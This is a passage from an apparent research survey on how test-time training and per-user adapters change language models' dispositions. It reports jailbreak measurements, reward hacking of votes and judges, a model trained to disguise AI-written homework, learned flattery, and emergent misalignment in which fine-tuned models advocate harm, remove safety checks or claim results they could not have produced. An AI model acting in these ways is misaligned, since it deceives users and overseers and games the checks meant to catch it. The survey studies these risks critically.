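The calculation above treats each prompt separately, but every update changes weights that all prompts use. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through TTRL runs. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, the models learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems from scratch, while their accuracy fell on 21.6% that they could initially solve. Llama-3.2-3B, which fared worst of the three models on MATH-500, got worse on 53.8% of problems and learned 0.2%, yet its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues explain that the losses were hidden by gains on problems the model already solved fairly often.

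On the problems that ended badly in that run, the correct answer received about 58% of votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. The formula can't explain this drop on problems where the correct answer was ahead, because its lead should have grown. The most likely cause is interference from updates on other, harder problems, which is also how Lin and colleagues interpret it. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of MATH-500 reliably, got worse on only 0.8% of the problems.

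Interference can also help. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, another American mathematics contest, its average accuracy rose to more than 20 points above the untrained model's majority-vote score. Reinforcing only the original majority answers couldn't have produced that gain, so some wrong majorities must have become right. The two papers used different models and measures of learning, so whether interference helps more than it harms probably depends on how much the model knew beforehand.

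Later methods filter out weak majorities or weight votes by confidence, but *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most of them still rely on how often an answer appears.

### Traits that do not change the answer

*CoRE* (2026) describes majority voting as reducing each response to its final answer and each answer to a count. In that paper's comparison, voting raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 pairings of model and benchmark, so the count is a useful signal. But it contains no information about tone, candour or how the model reached its answer. Two solutions with the same final answer earn the same reward, even if one of them relies on an invented theorem.

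Such traits can still become more or less common if they tend to accompany one answer. Suppose a model writes in an overconfident tone in 40% of the responses that reach answer A and in 10% of those that reach B. If 60% of responses reach A, the tone appears in 28% of all responses. Once training has pushed A to nearly 100%, the tone appears in about 40%, although training never rewarded the tone itself. If the tone had mostly accompanied B, it would have become less common. Training has no consistent effect on a trait that is equally common in rewarded and unrewarded responses, though chance can still change its frequency in a short run.

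Response length is one trait that demonstrably changed. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 on the easiest level and from 1,751 to 985 on the hardest. The reward doesn't mention length, but the software cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, and an unfinished response is unlikely to contain the winning answer. Short solutions may also be right more often. This side effect saves computation, but a less welcome trait could increase in the same way if it tends to accompany winning answers in the base model, and few people would check for that before starting a run.

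### Effects on refusals and reasoning

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured how TTRL affects a model's refusals. They used five small chat models: Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each run trained a rank-64 adapter, with 64 votes per prompt and eight prompts per step. Afterwards they gave the model harmful requests from public collections of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) and used a separate safety model to measure the share it answered harmfully.

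In the first experiment, the models trained for 250 steps only on AMC problems. Across five models and three jailbreak collections, 14 of the 15 harmful-answer rates changed by six percentage points or less. The exception was Llama 3B on one collection, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%.

Khattar and colleagues then mixed other prompts into the AMC set, six for every ten AMC problems. They lengthened these runs to 350 steps so that the models still saw as much mathematics. The extra prompts were harmful requests in one version and ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, in another. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on JailbreakV-28k, a jailbreak collection that also supplied the harmful requests for the fourth column.

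| Model | Before | After mathematics alone | With harmful requests added | With ordinary instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama 1B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama 3B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The fourth column fits the vote calculation. These models already refused most of the harmful requests, and TTRL made them refuse more. Including the two other jailbreak collections, the model initially gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the requests in twelve cases. That rate fell in eleven of them and stayed at 1% in the other.

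In the remaining three cases, the model started out mostly compliant. Compliance rose from 82% to 94% for Qwen 1.5B, barely changed for Llama 8B (90% to 88%), and fell from 74% to zero for Qwen 0.5B, which reversed the dominant behaviour rather than amplifying it.

The way the software counts votes could explain this. When a response has no numerical answer, the software uses the response's last token instead. Refusals tend to end in the same phrases, whereas harmful answers end in many different ways. If 20 of 64 responses are refusals with the same ending and the other 44 each end differently, refusal wins the vote with 31% of the samples. Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why refusals grew more strongly than compliance in general. TTRL therefore amplifies the most common extracted answer, which can differ from the model's most common behavior.

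The ordinary instructions had the more worrying effect, because the training data contained nothing harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose in all five models, by 11 to 16 points in three of them. The two- and three-point rises in the others could be noise, since Qwen 1.5B's rate varied between 21% and 25% during training on mathematics alone. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward strengthened a general tendency to follow instructions, which carried over to harmful ones. They compared different prompts under the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether voting caused the change or whether any training on those instructions would have done so.

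Both mixtures also reduced what the models gained in mathematics. The next table gives AMC accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before | After mathematics alone | With harmful requests added | With ordinary instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
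| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The paper reports both 14.0 and 11.0, in different places, for Llama 8B after training on mathematics alone, but every mixed run ended below both figures. Llama 3B was worse at mathematics after training than before. When the mix included a different jailbreak collection, Llama 8B ended at 0.0%.

In the training logs, Llama 8B began opening its solutions to different problems with almost the same words, and Llama 1B often declared that a problem was a classic one with the answer 0. Zuo and colleagues had argued that voting mitigates reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) because the label comes from the model itself. But a model that gives the same answer every time, such as 0, always matches its own vote and earns full reward.

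Giving rewards only when the winning answer was a number removed both effects for Qwen 0.5B when the extra prompts were simple harmful requests, but this filter failed against prompts written to get around it. It would also prevent learning from most of what people ask a chatbot. All five models are small, and Khattar and colleagues applied no penalty for moving away from the base model, so the changes may well be smaller in larger models or with more careful settings.

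### A score from a program

If a program can measure how good an attempt is, training doesn't need a vote among the model's answers. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which uses such measurements to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time. One task was to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, for a matrix operation used in protein-structure prediction. Faster kernels scored higher, and kernels whose output failed the correctness checks scored zero.

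Each step begins by choosing eight starting points from the solutions found so far, favoring those that score well or have rarely been tried. The model writes 64 attempts from each, the program scores all 512, and one gradient step updates a rank-32 adapter. After 50 steps the model has made 25,600 attempts at a cost of around $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a researcher who wants a record-breaking kernel needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt $a$ by

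$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[ e^{\beta R} \right]}$$

and uses $w(a) - 1$ as its advantage, together with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The average is over the attempts from the same starting point, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the best ones dominate. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average would give them advantages of −1, 0 and 1. With $\beta = 2$ they get about −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, so the middling attempt becomes less likely too.

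TTT-Discover's best kernel took 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, against 1,371 for the fastest human entry. The same number of attempts without training or reuse of earlier solutions gave 5,390. In a separate comparison, reuse without training gave 2,061, and reuse with training gave 1,203. Training without reuse gave 5,274, almost no improvement. Later systems have produced faster kernels. When Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed several kernels on one chip for *HarnessTTT*, TTT-Discover's took 1,291 microseconds and their own best took 1,095.

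TTT-Discover delivers a program, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the model can score badly on average as long as it succeeds once. An operator can therefore discard the adapter after the run, along with any odd disposition it picked up, and ask an expert to inspect the program. But the model can still narrow quickly during the run. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reports that on one mathematics problem, TTT-Discover's attempts had narrowed to hand-written evolutionary search loops by the third epoch, while a variant that kept exploring found a better program by calling a standard library.

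### When the scorer is wrong

Timing a kernel gives much better supervision than a vote, because the model can't make the kernel faster by producing the same answer more often. But training improves the measured score, which may leave out something that matters. The contest organisers who reviewed the winning kernels noted that storing values at lower precision was within the rules but could cause numerical instability in full workloads. TTT-Discover also improved a method for removing noise from gene-activity data, and the biologist who reviewed it cautioned that better benchmark numbers may not bring new biological insight. Both solutions were valid, and the denoising method kept its advantage on two datasets that weren't used in training, but these cases show that a valid solution can improve the score more than it serves the intended purpose.

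Voting almost always suppresses a behaviour that appears once in 64 samples, but a scorer can strongly reinforce it if it is an exploit. When one sample fools the scorer on a problem where every honest attempt fails, it receives the only reward in its group. Under GRPO its advantage is then $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9, nearly ten times that of a member of a 60% majority. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) identifies this effect on hard prompts. TTT-Discover uses a different formula, but it is also designed to favour the single best score, however it was obtained.

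Training can strengthen a trick only after the model has produced it. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from that paper's untrained model matched any of 14 known hacking patterns. At that rate, a run of 25,600 attempts would contain about three such responses, though the rate could be very different on another model or task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model for 150 steps against several deliberately degraded scorers and likewise found that models exploit a scorer's leniency about behaviour they can already produce.

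How common a hack is at the start of training also matters. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when half of the accepted answers were initially hacks, the acceptance rate rose throughout training while the share of correct answers fell. When a tenth were initially hacks, both rose throughout the experiment. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of scorer errors, describes a run in which accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker consistently accepted the wrong answer "python". The model didn't exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

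Scorers that use a language model as judge seem especially easy to game. During reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted wrong results. Adding a style check fixed the problem. The discovery tasks in *CURIO* (2026) are harder to game because each candidate program runs in a sandbox with a time limit, a fixed formula computes its score, and a program that fails the feasibility check gets zero. None of these protections apply when a user's approval serves as the score.

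Ma and colleagues take further precautions because they think a score can't show whether an improvement is real or an exploit. Their system trains an adapter for a separate model that writes tools and instructions, and leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged. The tools can't access the scorer's code, the true answers or the network, and each must pass automatic checks before use. A person can read the tools and instructions after the run. Ma and colleagues say that they are describing their own protocol and that nobody has independently verified these controls.

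## Adapters trained on one user's history

An operator can delete an adapter trained on a single problem once the model has answered it, but has to keep an adapter trained on one user's history. That history usually comes with no answer key or scoring program, so designers have to choose what counts as the right output. They have used the user's past work, the user's reactions to the model, and facts that a second model extracted from old conversations.

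### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed the simplest method, One PEFT Per User (OPPU), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. They tested OPPU on LaMP, a public benchmark built from individual people's records, such as their film tags, product reviews and tweets.

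OPPU begins by turning the history into training pairs. Someone who tagged 56 films supplies 56 pairs, each with a film's description as the input and the chosen tag as the target. Tweets have no matching inputs, so OPPU trains on those by plain next-token prediction. It then fits an adapter $\Delta$ for user $u$ by lowering the cross-entropy loss

$$L_u(\Delta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in H_u} \log p_{\Theta + \Delta}(y \mid x)$$

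where $H_u$ is the user's set of pairs and $\Theta$ is the base model. Here $\Theta$ was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, after Tan and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the same task with other people's data. When the user sends a request, the server applies that user's $\Delta$.

Each adapter has rank 8 and trains for only two or three passes over the user's history, or about 30 gradient steps for a typical tweet history and 960 for a typical set of product reviews. Training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on a server with three graphics cards, or roughly seven seconds to seven minutes per person.

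On film tagging, where the model picks one of 15 tags, the unpersonalised model matched the user's choice 47.8% of the time and the adapted model 60.0%. Retrieval, which searches the history for relevant entries and puts them in the context, did about as well, reaching 62.2% with four entries. Combining the adapter with retrieval gave 64.5%. On news headlines the adapter barely helped, raising a score for word overlap with the journalist's headline from 0.186 to 0.191.

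The adapter had a clearer advantage when the history contained nothing close to the request. In one task the model had to guess which of two papers a researcher would cite. When Tan and colleagues kept only the least similar entries in each history, accuracy with retrieval fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. So the adapter had probably learned something general about the person as well as specific examples. Personal adapters are meant to do this, but it also means that a person's habits can carry over to requests unlike anything in their history.

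OPPU's loss rewards only resemblance to the user. If a journalist exaggerates in every headline, training makes exaggerated headlines more likely, and this counts as an improvement on LaMP. Tan and colleagues warn that biased personal data could lead to biased output. They did not measure honesty or refusals, and each user's data covered a single task, so their results can't show whether a habit learned from headlines would also appear in answers to medical questions.

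### How much of an adapter is personal

Tan and colleagues also compared the adapters with each other and found cosine similarities of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 would mean that two adapters point in the same direction. The comparison included the matrix $A$, which normally starts as random numbers, so adapters that began from the same random numbers would look alike even if they had learned nothing in common.

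Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, looked instead at the changes the adapters make to the model's matrices. They trained OPPU adapters for many users, found the 32 output directions that best described one group's changes, and measured how much of the changes for other, held-out users lay along those directions. Across four LaMP tasks, the directions captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the held-out users' "update energy", which normally means the sum of an update's squared entries. The random baseline fits that reading, since 32 random directions out of 4,096 should capture 32/4,096, or 0.78%, and they did.

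Some of the overlap had little to do with individual users, since directions from random groupings of the same size also captured a substantial share of the energy, though 14 to 21 percentage points less than directions from real users. A third to nearly a half of the energy lay outside the 32 directions, so the adapters could still differ considerably from user to user.

These figures describe the geometry of the updates and don't measure dispositions. Two adapters could share most of their energy because both teach the model to answer with a single tag, while the small remainder in one could still weaken the model's refusals. The effect of a shared direction also depended heavily on the request. When Sui and colleagues measured how strengthening a direction changed the loss, differences among a single user's queries accounted for 82.7% of the variation on film tagging and 61.3% on news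 categories, after they adjusted for overall sensitivity. Shared directions matter for risk because one unwanted change could recur in many users' adapters, but nobody has yet linked these directions to any such change.

Sui and colleagues used the overlap to build a much smaller personal part. Their OPPU configuration stores 4.19 million numbers per user, which is what rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks add up to. Their own system, LINEUP, trains eight. It keeps a bank of 32 shared adapter pieces, trained in advance on other people's data. The user's history determines a shortlist of pieces, and the current request determines how the system mixes four of them. The eight numbers, written $c_u$, then adjust the model's internal state:

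$$h' = h + a \, V c_u$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $V$ is a shared matrix that turns eight numbers into a correction, and $a$ selects the positions in the text where the correction applies. The user's run changes only $c_u$.

LINEUP got 64.5% on film tagging, against 61.9% for OPPU in the same experiments and 47.0% with no personalisation. Most of the gain needed no training on the user. Choosing and mixing the shared pieces gave 63.4%. Predicting a starting value of $c_u$ from the user's history raised this to 63.9%, and gradient steps on $c_u$ added the last 0.6 points. The adapters for 1,024 users took about 151 megabytes, against 8.6 gigabytes for OPPU.

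A run that trains eight numbers can push the model only in directions that the developer trained beforehand, and Sui and colleagues prove a limit on how far the numbers can move in a fixed number of steps. An operator could in principle test those directions once for all users. But nobody can tell what disposition the model has from the eight numbers alone, and a fault in one of the shared pieces would affect every user whose history selected that piece.

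### Learning from a user's replies

LaMP's records contain the outputs a person prefers, whereas in a conversation the person mostly reacts to what the model wrote. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these reactions into weight updates while the user keeps working with OpenClaw, an AI agent installed on the user's computer.

A server runs the model and receives each new message from the user's machine. Because that message reflects the user's reaction to the previous answer, a second model, the judge, reads both and scores the answer +1, −1 or 0. The judge is instructed to treat thanks, or simply moving on, as good and a request to redo or change something as bad. In the experiments with personal agents, the judge was a copy of the small model that wrote the answers.

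When a reply contains a usable correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as an instruction to check the file first. The system computes the probabilities the model would have given each token if the hint had been in its prompt, and trains the model towards them without the hint. For each of the four likeliest tokens $v$ at a given position, the push is

$$A_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left( \log \pi_{\text{hint}}(v) - \log \pi(v),\; -1,\; 1 \right)$$

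where $\pi$ is the model's probability without the hint, $\pi_{\text{hint}}$ its probability with it, and $w_v$ the token's share of the probability among those four. Suppose the model would open with a bold heading 40% of the time, but only 5% of the time after a hint to write plainly. The difference in logs is −2.08, which the clip cuts to −1, so that one hint can't push the weights too hard. The update adds this signal to the one from the score, and runs each time the server has collected 16 samples.

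The score does not depend on whether the answer was true. If the model invents a source and the user thanks it and moves on, the judge's instructions favour a +1. This kind of feedback was enough to make the writing tutor described earlier praise every essay.

### A student who wants to hide the help

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated people, each played by a larger language model, who worked on school mathematics problems. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. The teacher wanted warm comments, measured by phrases such as "well done!". The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and asked for a rewrite whenever an answer contained bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result.

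Every session opened with a fixed message that never mentioned the preference. Training counted as successful once the model's first response satisfied the person in three consecutive sessions. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials in three setups: updating the weights for one person alone, saving notes with a text-memory tool called Mem0, and having one model learn from all three people at once.

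| Simulated user | Weight updates, one user | Text memory, one user | Weight updates, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 19.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| Teaching assistant | 11.8 | 16.0 | 8.2 |
| Teacher | 14.0 | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| Mean | 15.0 | 15.1 | 10.3 |

Training on the student's wishes, described this way, rewards concealment. Each time the student asks for a rewrite, the recognisably AI-written answer gets a score of −1, so training favours versions that a teacher would be less likely to question. After enough sessions, the model disguises its work without being asked. In one published example, the model first answered with a bold "10 times" and a note that it hadn't changed any files yet. After training, it gave the whole solution as a plain paragraph.

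The paper describes the student in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the student is trying not to appear to rely on AI. In an appendix, the instructions for the simulated student describe someone who wants to learn the method step by step. These instructions forbid the student to ask the AI to hide its help or make the answer look like the student's own, but they tell the student to complain when an answer is too polished or formal. It is unclear which version was used to produce the published numbers.

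The difference between the two students may have little effect on the weights. Both object to formal, heavily formatted answers, so the scores could be nearly the same, and only the wording of the hints might reveal the motive. A model that has learned that this person likes plain prose would pass the test, and so would one that has learned to help people hide where their work came from. Telling them apart would require checking how the trained model behaves elsewhere, for example when a teacher asks it whether an AI wrote an essay. Wang and colleagues counted sessions and did not run such a check. Experiments on how far short runs generalise could test whether a lesson this narrow can spread, as in emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples).

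Text memory learned what the student wanted faster than separate weight updates did, and it stores this in a readable note. Weight updates clearly outperformed text memory only when the three people shared a model. Sharing creates a different problem, because the same model both learns to disguise the student's homework and grades it.

The teacher's case is closer to flattery. One comment on a pupil's work originally read "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, a comment on the same answer was five short paragraphs of praise, each ending in an emoji. The pupil's answer was right, but a test that looks for warm phrases would also give credit for the same praise of a wrong answer.

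### Consolidating conversations overnight

Updating after every few replies makes the model follow the user's recent reactions closely. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a slower cycle in which the model keeps the day's conversations in its context and a nightly run transfers what it learned from them into an adapter.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reads the transcripts three times and extracts short statements, for example that the user wants the model to change only the code they asked about. For each statement, it writes 20 brief conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B then trains for eight passes on these invented conversations, about 18,000 per user. At eight conversations per batch, the run takes roughly 18,000 gradient steps, compared with a few dozen to a few hundred for OPPU, but it still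 fits into one night.

Dennis and colleagues compared the adapter with compaction, in which an assistant replaces a long conversation with a summary when the context fills up. They generated dialogue for ten software projects, each starting with a conversation of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens. After three rounds of summarising and continuing, they asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations. The model with the adapter had no context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

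| Subject of the question | No memory | Three rounds of compaction | Nightly adapter | Full original conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the user wants the model to work | 31.8 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Fixes for earlier mistakes | 9.1 | 36.3 | 74.6 | 93.0 |
| Facts about the project | 7.7 | 31.5 | 78.2 | 89.3 |
| All questions | 11.8 | 36.8 | 80.4 | 90.1 |

The comparison probably favors the adapter. Its training data came from the complete transcripts, while the compaction method had only its own summaries. The same model wrote the conversations, extracted the training facts and test questions, and graded the answers. Dennis and colleagues didn't test a searchable file of the extracted statements, which is the obvious text-based alternative because the method already produces them.

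The first row, which covers the user's wishes about how the model should work, matters most for dispositions. The adapter did better here than in any other category, and slightly better than a model with the whole conversation in context. These wishes include whether to confirm before a destructive operation and how to handle disagreement. An instruction to stop arguing would belong to the same category as an instruction to give shorter answers, and the training run would encode both in the same way.

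Unlike training on raw messages, this design allows a person or a filter to review the extracted statements before training starts. But those statements don't fully determine what the model learns from the thousands of conversations written to illustrate them. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that errors and biases in a day's conversations can end up in the weights, and that they have not measured effects on refusals or safety. They recommend a standard audit of every adapter in production.

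Average loss on held-out questions, the usual measure of training progress, was also misleading. It was lowest after three passes and then rose, which normally signals overfitting, but the answers kept improving until the eighth pass. A small share of tokens caused the rise, because the model became badly wrong about a few exact words while most answers improved. By the twelfth pass, the loss at the 90th percentile had reached 11.9, about what a model would score by guessing uniformly over its whole vocabulary.

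### One adapter through a sequence of runs

Dennis and colleagues trained a fresh adapter for each additional conversation, using facts from all the conversations so far, and accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%. Retraining from scratch takes more compute as the history grows. Continuing to train the previous adapter on only the new data takes less.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, studied this choice in models small enough for a laptop. They trained one rank-8 adapter on three benchmark datasets in turn, to represent a user's changing needs: classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each stage made one pass through 500 examples, in about 31 gradient steps, and the full sequence took fewer than 100 steps.

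After each stage they measured the average KL divergence from the base model in next-token predictions, on a fixed set of prompts that never entered training:

$$D = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \sum_{y} p_k(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_k(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the set of prompts, $p_0$ the base model and $p_k$ the model after stage $k$. The table shows arithmetic accuracy in per cent and this divergence, averaged over three repetitions.

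| Model | Arithmetic, base model | Arithmetic, just before its own stage | Arithmetic, after its own stage | Divergence after bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 34 | 14 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 37 | 49 | 38 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51 | 44 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic, probably because the training targets contained only the final number. This would have trained the models not to work through a problem before answering. If so, about 31 training steps were enough to unintentionally remove a useful behavior. This would also explain part of the divergence, which is measured only on the first token of a response. A model that starts with a number instead of a sentence will score as very different even if little else has changed.

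Gemma moved furthest from its base model in both task orders, so the choice of base model affects how much training changes a model. Across 18 checkpoints, higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). This link was strong in the original task order but weak when Paula and colleagues reversed it. They don't consider the measure ready for use as an alarm threshold. Still, the method requires only a fixed set of prompts and a copy of the base model, with no knowledge of a user's data.

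### What was in use in late 2026

The main commercial assistants appear to personalise through text placed in the context. Dennis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that major platforms never update weights for individual users and that production assistants overwhelmingly rely on memory in the context. They wrote this as background to a proposal for updating weights per user, and did not survey products. The Oxford Martin essay's judgement in January 2026 that learning after release was still some way off in leading models is consistent with their account.

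Per-user weight updates exist outside chatbots. Apple's *Model Personalization*, part of the documentation for its Core ML software, describes how an app can update a model on the user's device with new labelled data. Its example is a coffee-shop app that gets better at recommending a mocha to someone who orders one every day. A model that learns this from one customer's orders has little scope for flattery or concealment. The documentation shows that on-device updating is an ordinary engineering option, but not that anyone applies it to a language model.

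Personal adapters can also spread without a platform's decision, since the code for OPPU and OpenClaw-RL is public. Dennis and colleagues measured 8.2 hours for a nightly run on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and estimated a cost of about $5 per user per night on rented hardware. They say training at home improves privacy because the user's accumulated knowledge stays in weights that the user owns. The developer who tested the base model would also never see the adapted one.

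## How much a short run can change a model's dispositions

An adaptation run could create a disposition that the base model lacks or strengthen one that it has but rarely shows. If runs only strengthen existing dispositions, evaluators who study the base model closely have some chance of finding the trouble before any user adapts it. They couldn't find a disposition that a run creates, because the base model would hold no trace of it. One way to tell which happened is to keep the base model's weights fixed and try to bring out the behaviour with a prompt or by changing the model's internal activations directly. If either works, the run didn't have to create the disposition.

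### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that advocated enslaving humans. This behavior, called emergent misalignment, did not appear after matched training on secure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and trained every version with three random seeds. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick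 ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The correct answers caused no misalignment, while all the wrong-advice datasets caused similar amounts, and more than insecure code did.

With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared only once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. Few users' histories would contain that much bad advice. However, a model can change in ways that the 44 questions don't detect. When the same team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests, the model scored 0% for misalignment on those questions, but it became more likely to claim results that required tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks when doing so helped with a task.

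They also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This too produced broad misalignment, even though a score contains far less information than a written answer. Versions of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard one, whereas safety training had made little difference in ordinary fine-tuning. They hypothesise that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model trains on its own outputs. If so, that behaviour matters most in adaptation runs that use reinforcement learning, which would fit the way majority voting strengthens whichever answer is already most common.

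### Fewer weights and fewer steps

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest setting that still produces emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause the effect.

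A rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 parameters, which leaves very little room to store a new character. The result is much easier to explain if the adapter strengthens something the rest of the network can already do.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) describe a typical run in more detail in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models, with roughly 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Each run trained a rank-32 adapter on a single pass through 5,400 examples, with 16 examples per gradient step, for about 338 steps. They then asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another model scored every answer for alignment and coherence.

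Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same subjects. This gap is too large to be chance, but the differences among the four models are less certain because Vetter and colleagues used only one random seed and a rate based on 240 answers has a standard error of about three points.

Eight training steps can change a model's dispositions in a small enough setting. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers pretrained a model on synthetic tasks that had an aligned and a misaligned variant, then trained it to use the aligned one. After eight steps on the misaligned variant of one easy task in one domain, the model used that variant in 15–18% of cases in other domains. The share of misaligned material in pretraining made almost no difference for this task, but for a harder task,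 the behaviour spread more widely when pretraining had contained more of it. This suggests that short runs depend more on earlier learning when the behaviour is difficult. The lowest share of misaligned material in pretraining was 32.5%, so the experiment doesn't show whether eight steps could create a behaviour that was absent from pretraining.

The effect also grows as the model learns the narrow data more thoroughly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment on unrelated questions usually rose as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice to find one that taught the advice equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but saw no meaningful improvement. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who concluded that models learn a general disposition to misbehave more easily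 than misbehaviour confined to one subject.

This makes a short run somewhat safer, since a run that stops while its loss is high should have shifted the model less. But a designer will usually stop when personalisation works best, and the nightly adapter reached that point only after eight passes.

### Traits the model already had

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the misalignment was present in GPT-4o before fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

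Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers took the 1,000 whose activity increased most after fine-tuning and tested each by steering, which adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned without changing its weights, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

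Vetter and colleagues repeated the test on their open models. Steering one feature made an aligned Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never had an effect. Subtracting a suitable feature from a misaligned model cut its rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. But only about a fifth of their candidate features caused misalignment, and how much a feature had changed during training didn't predict how strongly it would steer the model.

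Chen and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions without an autoencoder. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their method, which starts from a written description of a trait and prompts a model to show the trait and its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is the trait's persona vector. A developer can then monitor a model for movement along the vector or steer against it.

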